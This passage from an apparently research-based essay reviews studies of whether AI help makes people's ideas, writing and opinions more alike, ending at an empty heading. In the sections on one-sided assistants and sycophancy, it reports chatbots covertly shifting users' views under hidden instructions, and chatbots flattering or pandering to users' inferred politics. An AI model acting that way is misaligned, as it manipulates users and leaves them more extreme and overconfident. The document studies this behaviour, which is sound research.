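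Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that stories people write from AI-generated ideas are also more alike. But in the Indian and American texts, there is only weak evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about. The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi, and none of the unaided ones did. The first festival that GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas was about the same without suggestions (12.5%) as with them (13.9%). Many participants ignored the first suggestion and wrote about what they liked. The suggestions had a bigger effect on how they described it. For example, unaided writers mentioned the worship of the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, while those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

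*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ideas for products that college students could buy for less than $50 with ideas GPT-4 produced alone. Potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product, and GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth. GPT-4's ideas were also slightly less novel and substantially more alike. In a reanalysis of three earlier studies, AI-generated ideas were again less diverse, though the differences ranged from small to very large.

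A company that needs only one successful product might accept that trade-off, because it can discard every idea except the best. The trade-off is worse if its competitors use the same model and arrive at the same product. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models' ideas were more diverse, though still less diverse than people's. Combining models from different companies, varying the prompts, or generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 brought diversity almost up to the human level.

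The gap in diversity between people's ideas and models' ideas also depends on how researchers measure it, and embeddings can exaggerate it. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that people express the same idea in different words, while models describe different ideas in the same style. Two people's suggestions to eat plenty of fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37, but a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both had sensors, tracking and an app.

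Deng and colleagues instead sorted ideas by their content. They had people and separate sessions of GPT-4o each come up with ten fitness products, one at a time, and repeated the experiment with newer models. They describe two things that can reduce variety. First, every session of a model starts with the same mixture of knowledge, whereas people, such as a birdwatcher and a software engineer, know different things. Second, the first idea in a session tends to shape the ones that follow, as it does for people.

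Telling the model to answer as a different ordinary person in each session made its starting points more varied but made each session more repetitive. Having it write short titles and make them more different before expanding them reduced the repetition. With both instructions, the model's ideas were more diverse than people's. But neither this study nor the one by Terwiesch and colleagues shows what ideas people produce when they add their own thinking to a model's ideas.

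One experiment even found that AI made a group's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people brainstormed after seeing examples from earlier participants, in some conditions mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. When the mix included many AI ideas, the group's ideas became more diverse, though not more creative on average. Much of the difference arose because people who saw only one another's ideas increasingly imitated them, and the AI ideas interrupted that imitation. Participants also only read the AI ideas rather than working with a chatbot. How people work with an assistant may matter too. An exploratory analysis in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that participants' ideas became less diverse when the model led the work or made suggestions, but not in a question-based mode.

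### From individuals to society

AI help that makes a group's ideas more alike often benefits each person in it. Each ChatGPT user in the toy experiment probably came up with a better toy than they would have alone, and might never learn that eight other people had given theirs the same name. There is less evidence on whether AI narrows the range of one person's ideas. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that people who received a list of strategies from a model came up with more similar ideas in each round than unaided people did, whereas a list of ready-made ideas had no such effect. The groups also differed in a later phase, and the researchers worry that people may keep producing similar ideas after they stop using a model. One experiment can't show how long this would last.

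The evidence for society as a whole is observational. Sourati and colleagues studied 318,490 Reddit stories and 80,238 abstracts from 2018 to late 2024, and 379,583 local news articles until late 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the variance in complexity trended downward in all three. Until then, it had been rising slightly in the news articles and had shown no clear trend in the stories. In the abstracts, it had already been falling for years, and the decline became nearly three times as steep. Sourati and colleagues also mention a sharp drop at the time of the release, but only the news articles show one.

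Changes other than AI may also have reduced variety after 2022. New people may have started posting stories on Reddit, moderators may have changed their rules, and researchers may have moved to topics that call for more uniform abstracts. Sourati and colleagues partly address this with a program that detects AI-written text. In the Reddit stories and the abstracts, past levels of AI use helped to predict later variance, which makes AI a more plausible cause but doesn't rule out another change that first increased AI use and later reduced variety. The news articles showed no such link, but the test had little data because the articles ended only a year after ChatGPT's release.

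An influx of novices who rely on AI would make programs on Kaggle look more alike even if nobody changed how they worked. To test whether this explained the similarity, Burtch followed contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT and compared each with their own earlier work. By early 2026, the distance between their programs and their rivals' had fallen by 0.032 in syntax and by a negligible 0.002 in approach. So new arrivals aren't the whole explanation, although new software libraries or shared templates could still have contributed.

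The rewriting experiments show that AI can make wording more alike, and the trends show that wording did become more alike as AI text spread. Together they make it likely that AI caused some of the change, but they don't show how much. The effect on a community also depends on how many people use AI. If a fifth of writers have a model rewrite their texts, and this removes 30% of the variance among those texts, the variance across the whole community falls by about 6%. The drop would be smaller if the rewritten texts were also more complex on average, because the difference between users and non-users would add some variance back.

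Some evidence on meaning comes from real peer reviews of scientific papers. Abdulhai and colleagues analysed about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2026, each with one review by a person and one that a detector classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave scores about a point higher on average. They commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility and on whether methods would scale up. Both reviews were of the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain these differences. But reviewers who let AI write their reviews, against the conference's rules, may also differ from those who don't.

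The broadest evidence on ideas is Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41 million research papers, which Deng and colleagues cite. Scientists who used AI tools were more productive, but science covered a narrower range of topics. This may be because AI draws researchers to the same questions, or because it suits fields with plenty of data, where many people were already working.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) warn that AI risks standardizing reasoning as well as language. Their opinion article, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, draws together research from several fields. The warning is reasonable for people who let an assistant choose the argument or the method. But the large studies of everyday writing and code mostly measured how people express themselves, and the Kaggle contestants kept trying different approaches even as their code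 became more similar.

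## Whether AI help makes opinions more alike

A student who lets an assistant write a neutral essay about money and happiness may still believe that money makes people happy, so to find out whether AI changes opinions, researchers have to ask people what they think, usually in a survey. Many such experiments show that an assistant can persuade people. But persuasion doesn't necessarily make opinions more alike, because a whole group can change its mind without its members agreeing any more than before.

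### Moving opinions and bringing them together

Suppose five people rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 10, and their ratings are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. They all use an assistant that would rate it 8. If each person moves 20% of the way towards 8, the gap between any two people shrinks by 20%, and the variance falls by 36% (1 − 0.8²). If everyone instead moves up by 0.6, the average rises by the same amount as in the first case, but the variance doesn't change.

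| What happens | Ratings afterwards | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Everyone moves 20% of the way to 8 | 2.4, 4, 5.6, 7.2, 8.8 | 5.6 | 5.12 |
| Everyone moves up by 0.6 | 1.6, 3.6, 5.6, 7.6, 9.6 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Everyone moves 20% of the way to a stronger version of their own view | 0.8, 2.9, 5, 7.1, 9.2 | 5 | 8.82 |

In the last row, the assistant takes each user's side but argues for a position 25% further from the middle of the scale than theirs, so the person at 9 hears an argument for 10 and the person at 1 hears an argument for 0. The average stays at 5, so a study that reported only averages would show no effect, even though people's opinions had moved further apart.

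In real data, some people are easier to persuade than others, which adds variance and can hide a pull towards the assistant. On a scale that stops at 10, a uniform upward shift can also look like convergence, because people near the top have less room to move. A study of homogenization therefore has to measure the spread of opinions and compare it with the spread in a control group, but most studies report only the average change.

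A study can also build in its conclusion by assuming that chatbots pull users' opinions toward their own. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), criticized a Financial Times analysis which concluded that chatbots would nudge people away from extreme views. The newspaper's John Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate users, then averaged each simulated user's opinion with the chatbot's, weighting them 80% and 20%. With those weights, opinions have to converge unless the chatbot's position varies with the user's. Rosen-Birch also objects that the experiment cited to support the 20% weight tested models that researchers had told to persuade people.

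### Writing with a one-sided assistant

Research on how writing assistants affect opinions largely began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

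In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved opinions 0.19 standard deviations the other way. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the model, so they weren't just accepting text to finish quickly.

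Jakesch and colleagues didn't test whether opinions became more alike, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If "good", "undecided" and "not good" count as 1, 0 and −1, the answers of those who wrote alone have a variance of about 0.68. The size of the shift implies that about 25% of those who wrote with the favourable assistant still answered "not good", which gives a variance of about 0.66. So opinions moved but hardly came closer together, although three answer options are too few to show small changes.

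The two assistants also moved their users in opposite directions, so a country split evenly between them would become more divided. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises a different concern, that one biased model could sway a whole population if large numbers of people used it.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. On a five-point scale, those who got AI suggestions favouring testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's view than those who wrote alone. The effect was weaker for other participants, who read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

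Dolan reports only that the average opinion moved by half a point, which could mean strong convergence or none. If people averaged 3, the assistant argued for 5, and each person moved a quarter of the way toward 5, the average would rise by half a point and the variance would fall by 44%. The average would rise just as much if everyone moved up by half a point, but the variance would not change.

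In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote, which Jakesch and colleagues had not done. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, but the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

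Most participants in these experiments thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. In the social media experiment, only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant noticed its slant, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, had 19 people write about social media with a one-sided assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they wanted to say. One recalled, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought, and many accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't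 wrong". Writers still felt in control because they could reject or edit any sentence, but they hadn't chosen which ideas the assistant suggested.

Some writers argued against the suggestions they rejected, so the assistant still influenced what they wrote about. This may help explain another of Williams-Ceci's findings, that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions.

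Bhat and colleagues also sorted the text from 1,291 of the original social media sessions into 20 topics. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Each group covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone, though the evidence is mainly a two-dimensional plot of their sentences. The assistants had strong, deliberate slants, so an ordinary assistant might narrow the topics less. Writing about fewer topics doesn't mean the writers' opinions converged.

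### Discussing politics with ordinary assistants

In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with a model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade them. The direction and size of the shift depended on the stance the model took.

The best evidence on the spread of opinions comes from *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals, 65 in all, on subjects such as taxes, climate and chatbots. The rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

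The researchers compared the results with earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. The chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as deliberation had, which suggests that some of their influence came from information and good arguments.

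Deliberation had also brought people closer together, lowering the standard deviation of their opinions by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 for the political questions and 0.10 for those about chatbots. The increase was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so it doesn't establish that chatbots make opinions more varied. But it is hard to reconcile with a strong pull towards one position. For example, if the standard deviation started at 2.5 and everyone moved 20% of the way towards the same position, it would have fallen by 0.5.

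Differences in how people reacted could have hidden a pull toward a common view, because they widen the spread of opinions. They have less effect on the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, since individual differences largely cancel out in an average. If everyone moved 20% of the way toward a common view, that gap would also shrink by 20%. Deliberation had narrowed the gap by 0.31 points, but it barely changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03).

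The six models had very similar effects on people's opinions, even though users rated some much more enjoyable and accurate than others. People who choose different companies' assistants may therefore still find their opinions shifting in the same direction.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the chatbots may have failed to bring people's opinions closer together because they told users what they wanted to hear. An experiment in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) makes this explanation more plausible. When people debated a chatbot that began on the opposite side, the average gap between their position and the chatbot's fell from 3.46 to 1.71 points, mainly because the chatbot's position moved toward theirs. People's opinions changed only 0.12 points more than those of a control group that read fixed statements, a difference that was not significant.

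### Assistants that agree with everyone

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, warned that an agreeable assistant could put each user in a "filter bubble of one". A single model used by everybody could then make opinions more varied by giving different people different answers.

There is good evidence that sycophantic chatbots can make people's views more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with one that challenged their views did the opposite. The agreeable chatbot would therefore move people on opposite sides of an issue further apart, and the disagreeable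 one would bring them closer together. But when given a choice, people preferred the agreeable chatbot, and they considered it unbiased and the other one highly biased.

The researchers compared strongly agreeable chatbots with strongly disagreeable ones, and ordinary assistants may lie in between. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users whose political leanings the chatbots had to infer from the conversation. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to users with different leanings, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The users were language models, so the study doesn't show whether real people's opinions diverge.

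Outside politics, ordinary chatbots have strengthened people's confidence in their own ideas. In an experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average. The model behaved much like one told to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess, but random examples that fit the true rule made people deal with numbers they hadn't expected.

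AI models can also deepen a quarrel by agreeing with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model about a real conflict, people were less willing to take responsibility or make amends. If both sides of a quarrel consulted such a model, each could become more certain of being right.

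A balanced assistant could have the opposite effect by introducing people to arguments they wouldn't otherwise see, as the AI answers on The Washington Post's website did with news topics. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) also ran simulations with language models in place of people. In them, a neutral model drew groups away from extreme positions, while a model with access to users' profiles had the strongest influence.

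An assistant's effect on opinions thus depends on how it behaves. Assistants instructed to favour one side moved the average opinion towards that side. Those instructed to agree with people made their views more extreme, and those instructed to disagree made them less extreme. Ordinary assistants changed people's views on policy but did not measurably make those views more alike. Almost all of these results come from surveys taken soon after a single session.

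### Whether small effects build up

If each conversation about a topic pulled people 20% of the way towards the same position, and the effects lasted, ten conversations would remove about 99% of the variance, because each would leave 64% of it (0.64¹⁰ is about 0.01). The effects wouldn't build up if they wore off before the next conversation. The co-writing experiments didn't measure whether the shifts lasted for weeks. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that talking to a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction remained two months later. But in that study the model argued against a specific belief with evidence, which is quite different from autocomplete.

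AI's influence on opinions could also reach people who don't use it. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett quotes Sourati, who expects non-users to feel pressure to conform when many people around them speak and think in a certain way. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks of people, AI agents and a mixture of both. Opinions stayed most diverse in the human network, and negative opinions disappeared from the mixed one. However, the human and mixed networks were run only once each, so the difference could be due to chance.

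Models also learn from their users, which could create a feedback loop. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that such a loop could eventually fix a population in a false belief. In their mathematical model, each user gathers evidence about an unknown quantity, and an assistant combines all the users' beliefs and reports the result to them. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the assistant earlier, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The assistant then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

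Whether the loop grows or dies out depends on how much the users and the assistant trust each other. With n users, beliefs lock in if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the assistant gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the assistant's. Suppose 100 users each have one unit of evidence, and both weights are 0.2. The assistant takes in 20 units (100 × 0.2), and each user gets 4 units back (20 × 0.2). The original unit has quadrupled without anybody learning anything new. If this continues, the recycled evidence outweighs all new observations, and early errors become permanent. If both weights are 0.05, only a quarter of a unit comes back, the echo fades, and the users eventually find the truth.

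With a million users, even tiny weights would exceed the threshold, but the weights would probably shrink as the number of users grew. If the assistant averaged its users' beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/n, and beliefs would lock in only if users trusted the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to become less trusting as groups get larger, and that fact-checking and models' independent sources of knowledge also work against lock-in.

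They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, which repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four controversial topics, the copies converged on a view near one end of the scale. However, the copies received no outside evidence, and copies of one model may agree more readily than people do.

Some experimental evidence supports parts of the feedback loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and those who worked with a biased AI became more biased. People may be less willing to change their opinions on issues like the death penalty than their judgements of faces.

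Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT models on a public website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the diversity of those related to morality, politics or religion. The site switched to a newer version of a model four times. The researchers had the data to test three of these switches, and the trend in diversity turned downward at each one. But over the whole period, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, all six diversity measures pointed to a decline after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

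Even a clear decline in diversity would not show that opinions had become more alike, because the study measured what people wrote about, not what they believed. Two users who both ask about abortion add little topic diversity, even if one supports legal abortion and the other opposes it. A new version might also change the mix of topics by attracting different users or encouraging different tasks. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and suggest randomized experiments, either by AI companies or with a browser extension that alters chatbots' replies.

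## One answer against several: experiments with users

Most experiments so far compared people who had an AI assistant with people who had none. Far fewer varied the number of answers people got, and these measured different outcomes. Some measured accuracy (how often people ended up with the right answer) or, in creative tasks, the quality of their work. Others measured reliance (how often people followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong) or effort (the time and thought a task took). Only a handful measured population diversity. A design can improve one outcome and worsen another, so each result below applies only to the outcomes that experiment measured.

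### Passages that contradict each other

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to conflicting answers from an AI. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants first gave their own answer, then read one, two or three AI-written passages and answered three questions without looking anything up. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany but were otherwise much the same. Eighteen people saw each possible sequence of right and wrong passages.

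People who read conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable. Raw scores on the questions were similar, but theirs were higher after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were correct. Lee and colleagues call this score comprehension, but they marked answers against the truth, so someone who perfectly remembered an incorrect passage about Germany still lost a point.

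Conflict between passages raised scores significantly when people read two, but not when they read three. The researchers also reweighted their data to imitate AI systems that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every level of accuracy, people did better with two passages than with one, and worse with three. Many people who read three went with the majority, but that can't explain the lower scores, because a majority of three independent answers should beat a single one, as with the three advisers earlier. The researchers suspect that people skimmed when they had three passages. People also did worse on the main question when a wrong passage came first.

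The study also counted how many people switched from their own answer to the AI's. The table combines the study's figures. Where three passages conflicted, the majority answer is counted as the AI's.

| What the passages said | People who started wrong and switched to the AI's right answer | People who started right and switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
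| Two gave one answer, the third another | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Lee and colleagues take the lower switching rates as a sign that conflict encourages critical reading. But switching fell by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. Conflict made people rely on the AI less, without making them better at telling when to rely on it. Whether that helps or hurts depends on how often the AI is right.

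The researchers recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than about 90% of the time, and two when it is less accurate. This fits poorly with their simulation, in which the advantage of two passages grew as the AI became more accurate. At high accuracy the two passages nearly always agree, so part of the benefit may come from reading the same facts twice. The experiment also used only one question.

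### Shortlists that grow with uncertainty

Showing everyone the same number of answers ignores how certain the model is. Conformal prediction produces a shortlist that is longer when the model is less certain, and that contains the right answer at a chosen rate.

Suppose the list should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The method starts with, say, 99 examples whose answers are known. Each example's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The 90th lowest score becomes the threshold. If it is 0.85, the list for a new question includes every answer to which the model gives a probability above 15%. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, the list contains only the first. If the probabilities are 45%, 35% and 20%, it contains all three. The 90% guarantee requires new questions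 to resemble the examples. It also holds only on average, so the lists can miss the right answer more often on some kinds of question than on others.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists on 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object after seeing it for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They worked without help, with the model's three most likely answers, or with a conformal list. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

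In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed lists of three. On the emotions task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. The advantage was largest when the conformal list contained a single answer. Fixed lists made people more accurate than no help in only two of the tasks, and neither kind of list consistently saved time. People also chose from the fixed lists slightly more often than those lists contained the right answer, whereas with conformal lists the two rates nearly matched.

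When the researchers repeated the emotions task with longer conformal lists, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. This could be choice overload, in which too many options lead people to decide badly or feel worse about deciding. But a longer list also rules out fewer wrong answers, which would lower accuracy even without overload.

No group in this experiment saw only the model's top answer, which is what most assistants give. On two of the three tasks, that answer was right more often than the people who had lists. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time. An earlier experiment by Babbar and colleagues compared top answers with conformal lists, but Cresswell and colleagues object that its researchers hand-picked the images, partly to include cases where the top answer was wrong.

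*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises a more basic problem, that there is no single best way to use such a list. With a probability threshold of 15%, a model that gives two answers 80% and 16% produces the same list as one that gives them 49% and 48%. Someone with no knowledge of their own should take the first answer in the first case, while in the second case the two answers are almost equally likely to be right, but they can't tell from the list which case they are in.

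The experiment also differs from ordinary use of an assistant in two ways. Participants learned the right answer after every trial, so they could find out how much to trust the lists. And they chose from 10 or 20 fixed labels, whereas a question such as how to reduce traffic has no complete set of answers.

### Sources as an alternative to more answers

A page of search results also gives people several answers by different authors. Two experiments tested part of what such a page offers by giving people source material they could use to check an AI's answer.

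In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were accurate. Some had the full document, some had passages that a search tool had found in it, and some had an AI-written explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages were about as accurate as people with the full document, and faster. People with the AI explanations also decided quickly, but they trusted the explanations too much and were less accurate as a result. Long answers could make this overreliance worse.

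Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, links to sources, or both. The last column of the table is the average of people's accuracy when the AI was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

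| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Overall accuracy is low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Without an explanation, sources made people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Conflicting passages had not had this effect. A source gives people evidence for deciding between answers, but a second answer from the same model may give them only a reason for doubt.

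But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't, although those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. People also took longer when an answer had sources. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, they spent an average of 1.39 minutes on it if it had sources and 0.89 minutes if it didn't.

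When the AI's answer was wrong, people followed it 70% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time if the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference could be due to the particular questions rather than the contradictions. Participants could open the links but not search the web, so the study doesn't show how reading one AI answer compares with an ordinary search.

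### One story idea or several

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), people wrote short stories with no AI idea, one AI idea, or up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative. The improvement was larger for writers who could get up to five ideas. But the stories in both AI groups resembled one another more than unaided stories did, so offering several ideas did not restore the group's variety.

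*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) gives one reason. The ideas all came from a uniform prompt, so every writer chose from a similar list. Each writer saw ideas that were new to them, but thousands of these lists could still contain mostly the same few plots.

A longer list can make people's choices more alike. Suppose a model has 20 equally likely plots. If each writer gets one at random, two writers get the same plot 5% of the time. Now suppose each writer gets a random five of the 20 and chooses the best. If everyone has the same taste, the best plot appears on a quarter of the lists, and everyone who sees it takes it. The second-best plot is the top choice on another 20% of the lists. Two writers now choose the same plot about 15% of the time, three times as often as before, though most writers get a better plot than they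 would have with a single suggestion.

If tastes vary so much that all plots are equally popular, duplicates stay at 5%. The effect also depends on what the list replaces and whether people tend to take the first item, as in the earlier example of a thousand people choosing a programming language.

A more direct remedy is to give different people different lists. In the personas study, the model wrote plots in the role of various characters. Plots from any one persona were fairly alike, but they varied significantly more between personas. If each writer works with a different persona, each sees a narrow range of plots while the group as a whole sees a wide one, which is the reverse of what happens with a single shared list.

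### One assistant or two

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, compared one assistant with two. The analysis covered 247 people, who each wrote two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. One group had no assistant, another had either ChatGPT or Claude commenting on the text as they wrote, and a third had both, in different roles. For argumentative essays, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other checked the logic and evidence. For creative essays, one encouraged imagination while the other looked after structure.

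To measure diversity, the researchers had a language model pick out three to five key points from each essay, then calculated how similar the points were across writers given the same prompt.

| | No assistant | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of ideas | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Gain in quality over no assistant (five-point scale) | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none (p = .033), but not with two assistants than with none (p = .950). The direct comparison between one and two assistants was not significant (p = .065), so the experiment doesn't show that two preserve diversity better than one. All the differences in similarity are small. Kumar and colleagues report no correction for making three comparisons, and a standard correction would make the difference between one assistant and none non-significant.

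Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear. The two assistants came from different companies and had specialized roles, so the number of assistants was not the only difference between the groups. A single assistant playing both roles, or two copies of the same model, might have done as well. Differences between companies' models probably don't explain the effect on their own, because the single-assistant group was also split between ChatGPT and Claude.

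Both AI groups wrote significantly better essays than the unaided group, with no significant difference between the two. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the assistants, rated the essays' quality, but its ratings of 83 essays agreed fairly well with those of two people. Writers with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often than writers with one. One writer with both found it distracting when suggestions from ChatGPT and then Claude popped up beside the text. The two-assistant group also found the AI less helpful than the single-assistant group did, but felt more confident about writing on their own afterwards.

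A second experiment from the same paper combined good advice with wrong answers. People worked on two maths problems and later solved similar ones without help. In between, some talked to an AI tutor, some to two AI "peers" that made typical mistakes, some to all three, and some got no help. In the final test, people were right about 42% of the time with no help, 48% with the peers, 59% with the tutor and 65% with all three. Adding the peers to the tutor made no significant difference (p = .307), and the experiment had 315 usable participants, about half the number planned. The wrong answers did no visible harm, but participants knew in advance what kind of mistake each peer tended to make, a warning that users of an ordinary assistant don't get.

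### Suggestions, questions and finished ideas

An assistant can also leave the user to come up with alternatives. *Partnering with Generative AI* compared several ways of helping 486 people in Britain find new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. After participants wrote a first idea, the model did one of three things for different groups: it rewrote the idea, offered three suggestions at each of two stages, or asked questions to help them develop it. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and the last had no AI. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the final ideas.

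| What people had | Quality of ideas | Diversity of ideas | Mental workload (0–100) | Sense of ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 57 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 50 | 4.99 |
| One rewritten idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 41 | 5.03 |
| Sets of three suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 58 | 5.24 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 60 | 5.71 |

Comparing the rewritten idea with the suggestions roughly tests one answer against several. Suggestions took much more mental work, but the resulting ideas were not significantly better than those of people without AI, or significantly more diverse than the rewritten ones. The researchers read 20 conversations from each group and found that 90% of people accepted the rewritten idea without developing it, while 80% of those given suggestions added nothing or only minor details. Questions improved quality and kept ideas diverse,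 although people found them at least as demanding as suggestions.

The results for diversity changed in a second experiment, where 640 people invented products for students. Ideas were about one standard deviation more diverse with suggestions than with rewriting, but only 0.39 standard deviations more diverse with questions than with rewriting. As in the first experiment, questions and rewriting improved quality compared with no AI, and suggestions did not. The researchers think suggestions inspire people more when the task draws on needs they know from their own lives. The first experiment also treated the groups unequally, because only people in the rewriting group had to keep their first idea to ten words. In the question mode, the model supplied facts about car parts and analogies from other fields as well as questions.

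### A map of the possible answers

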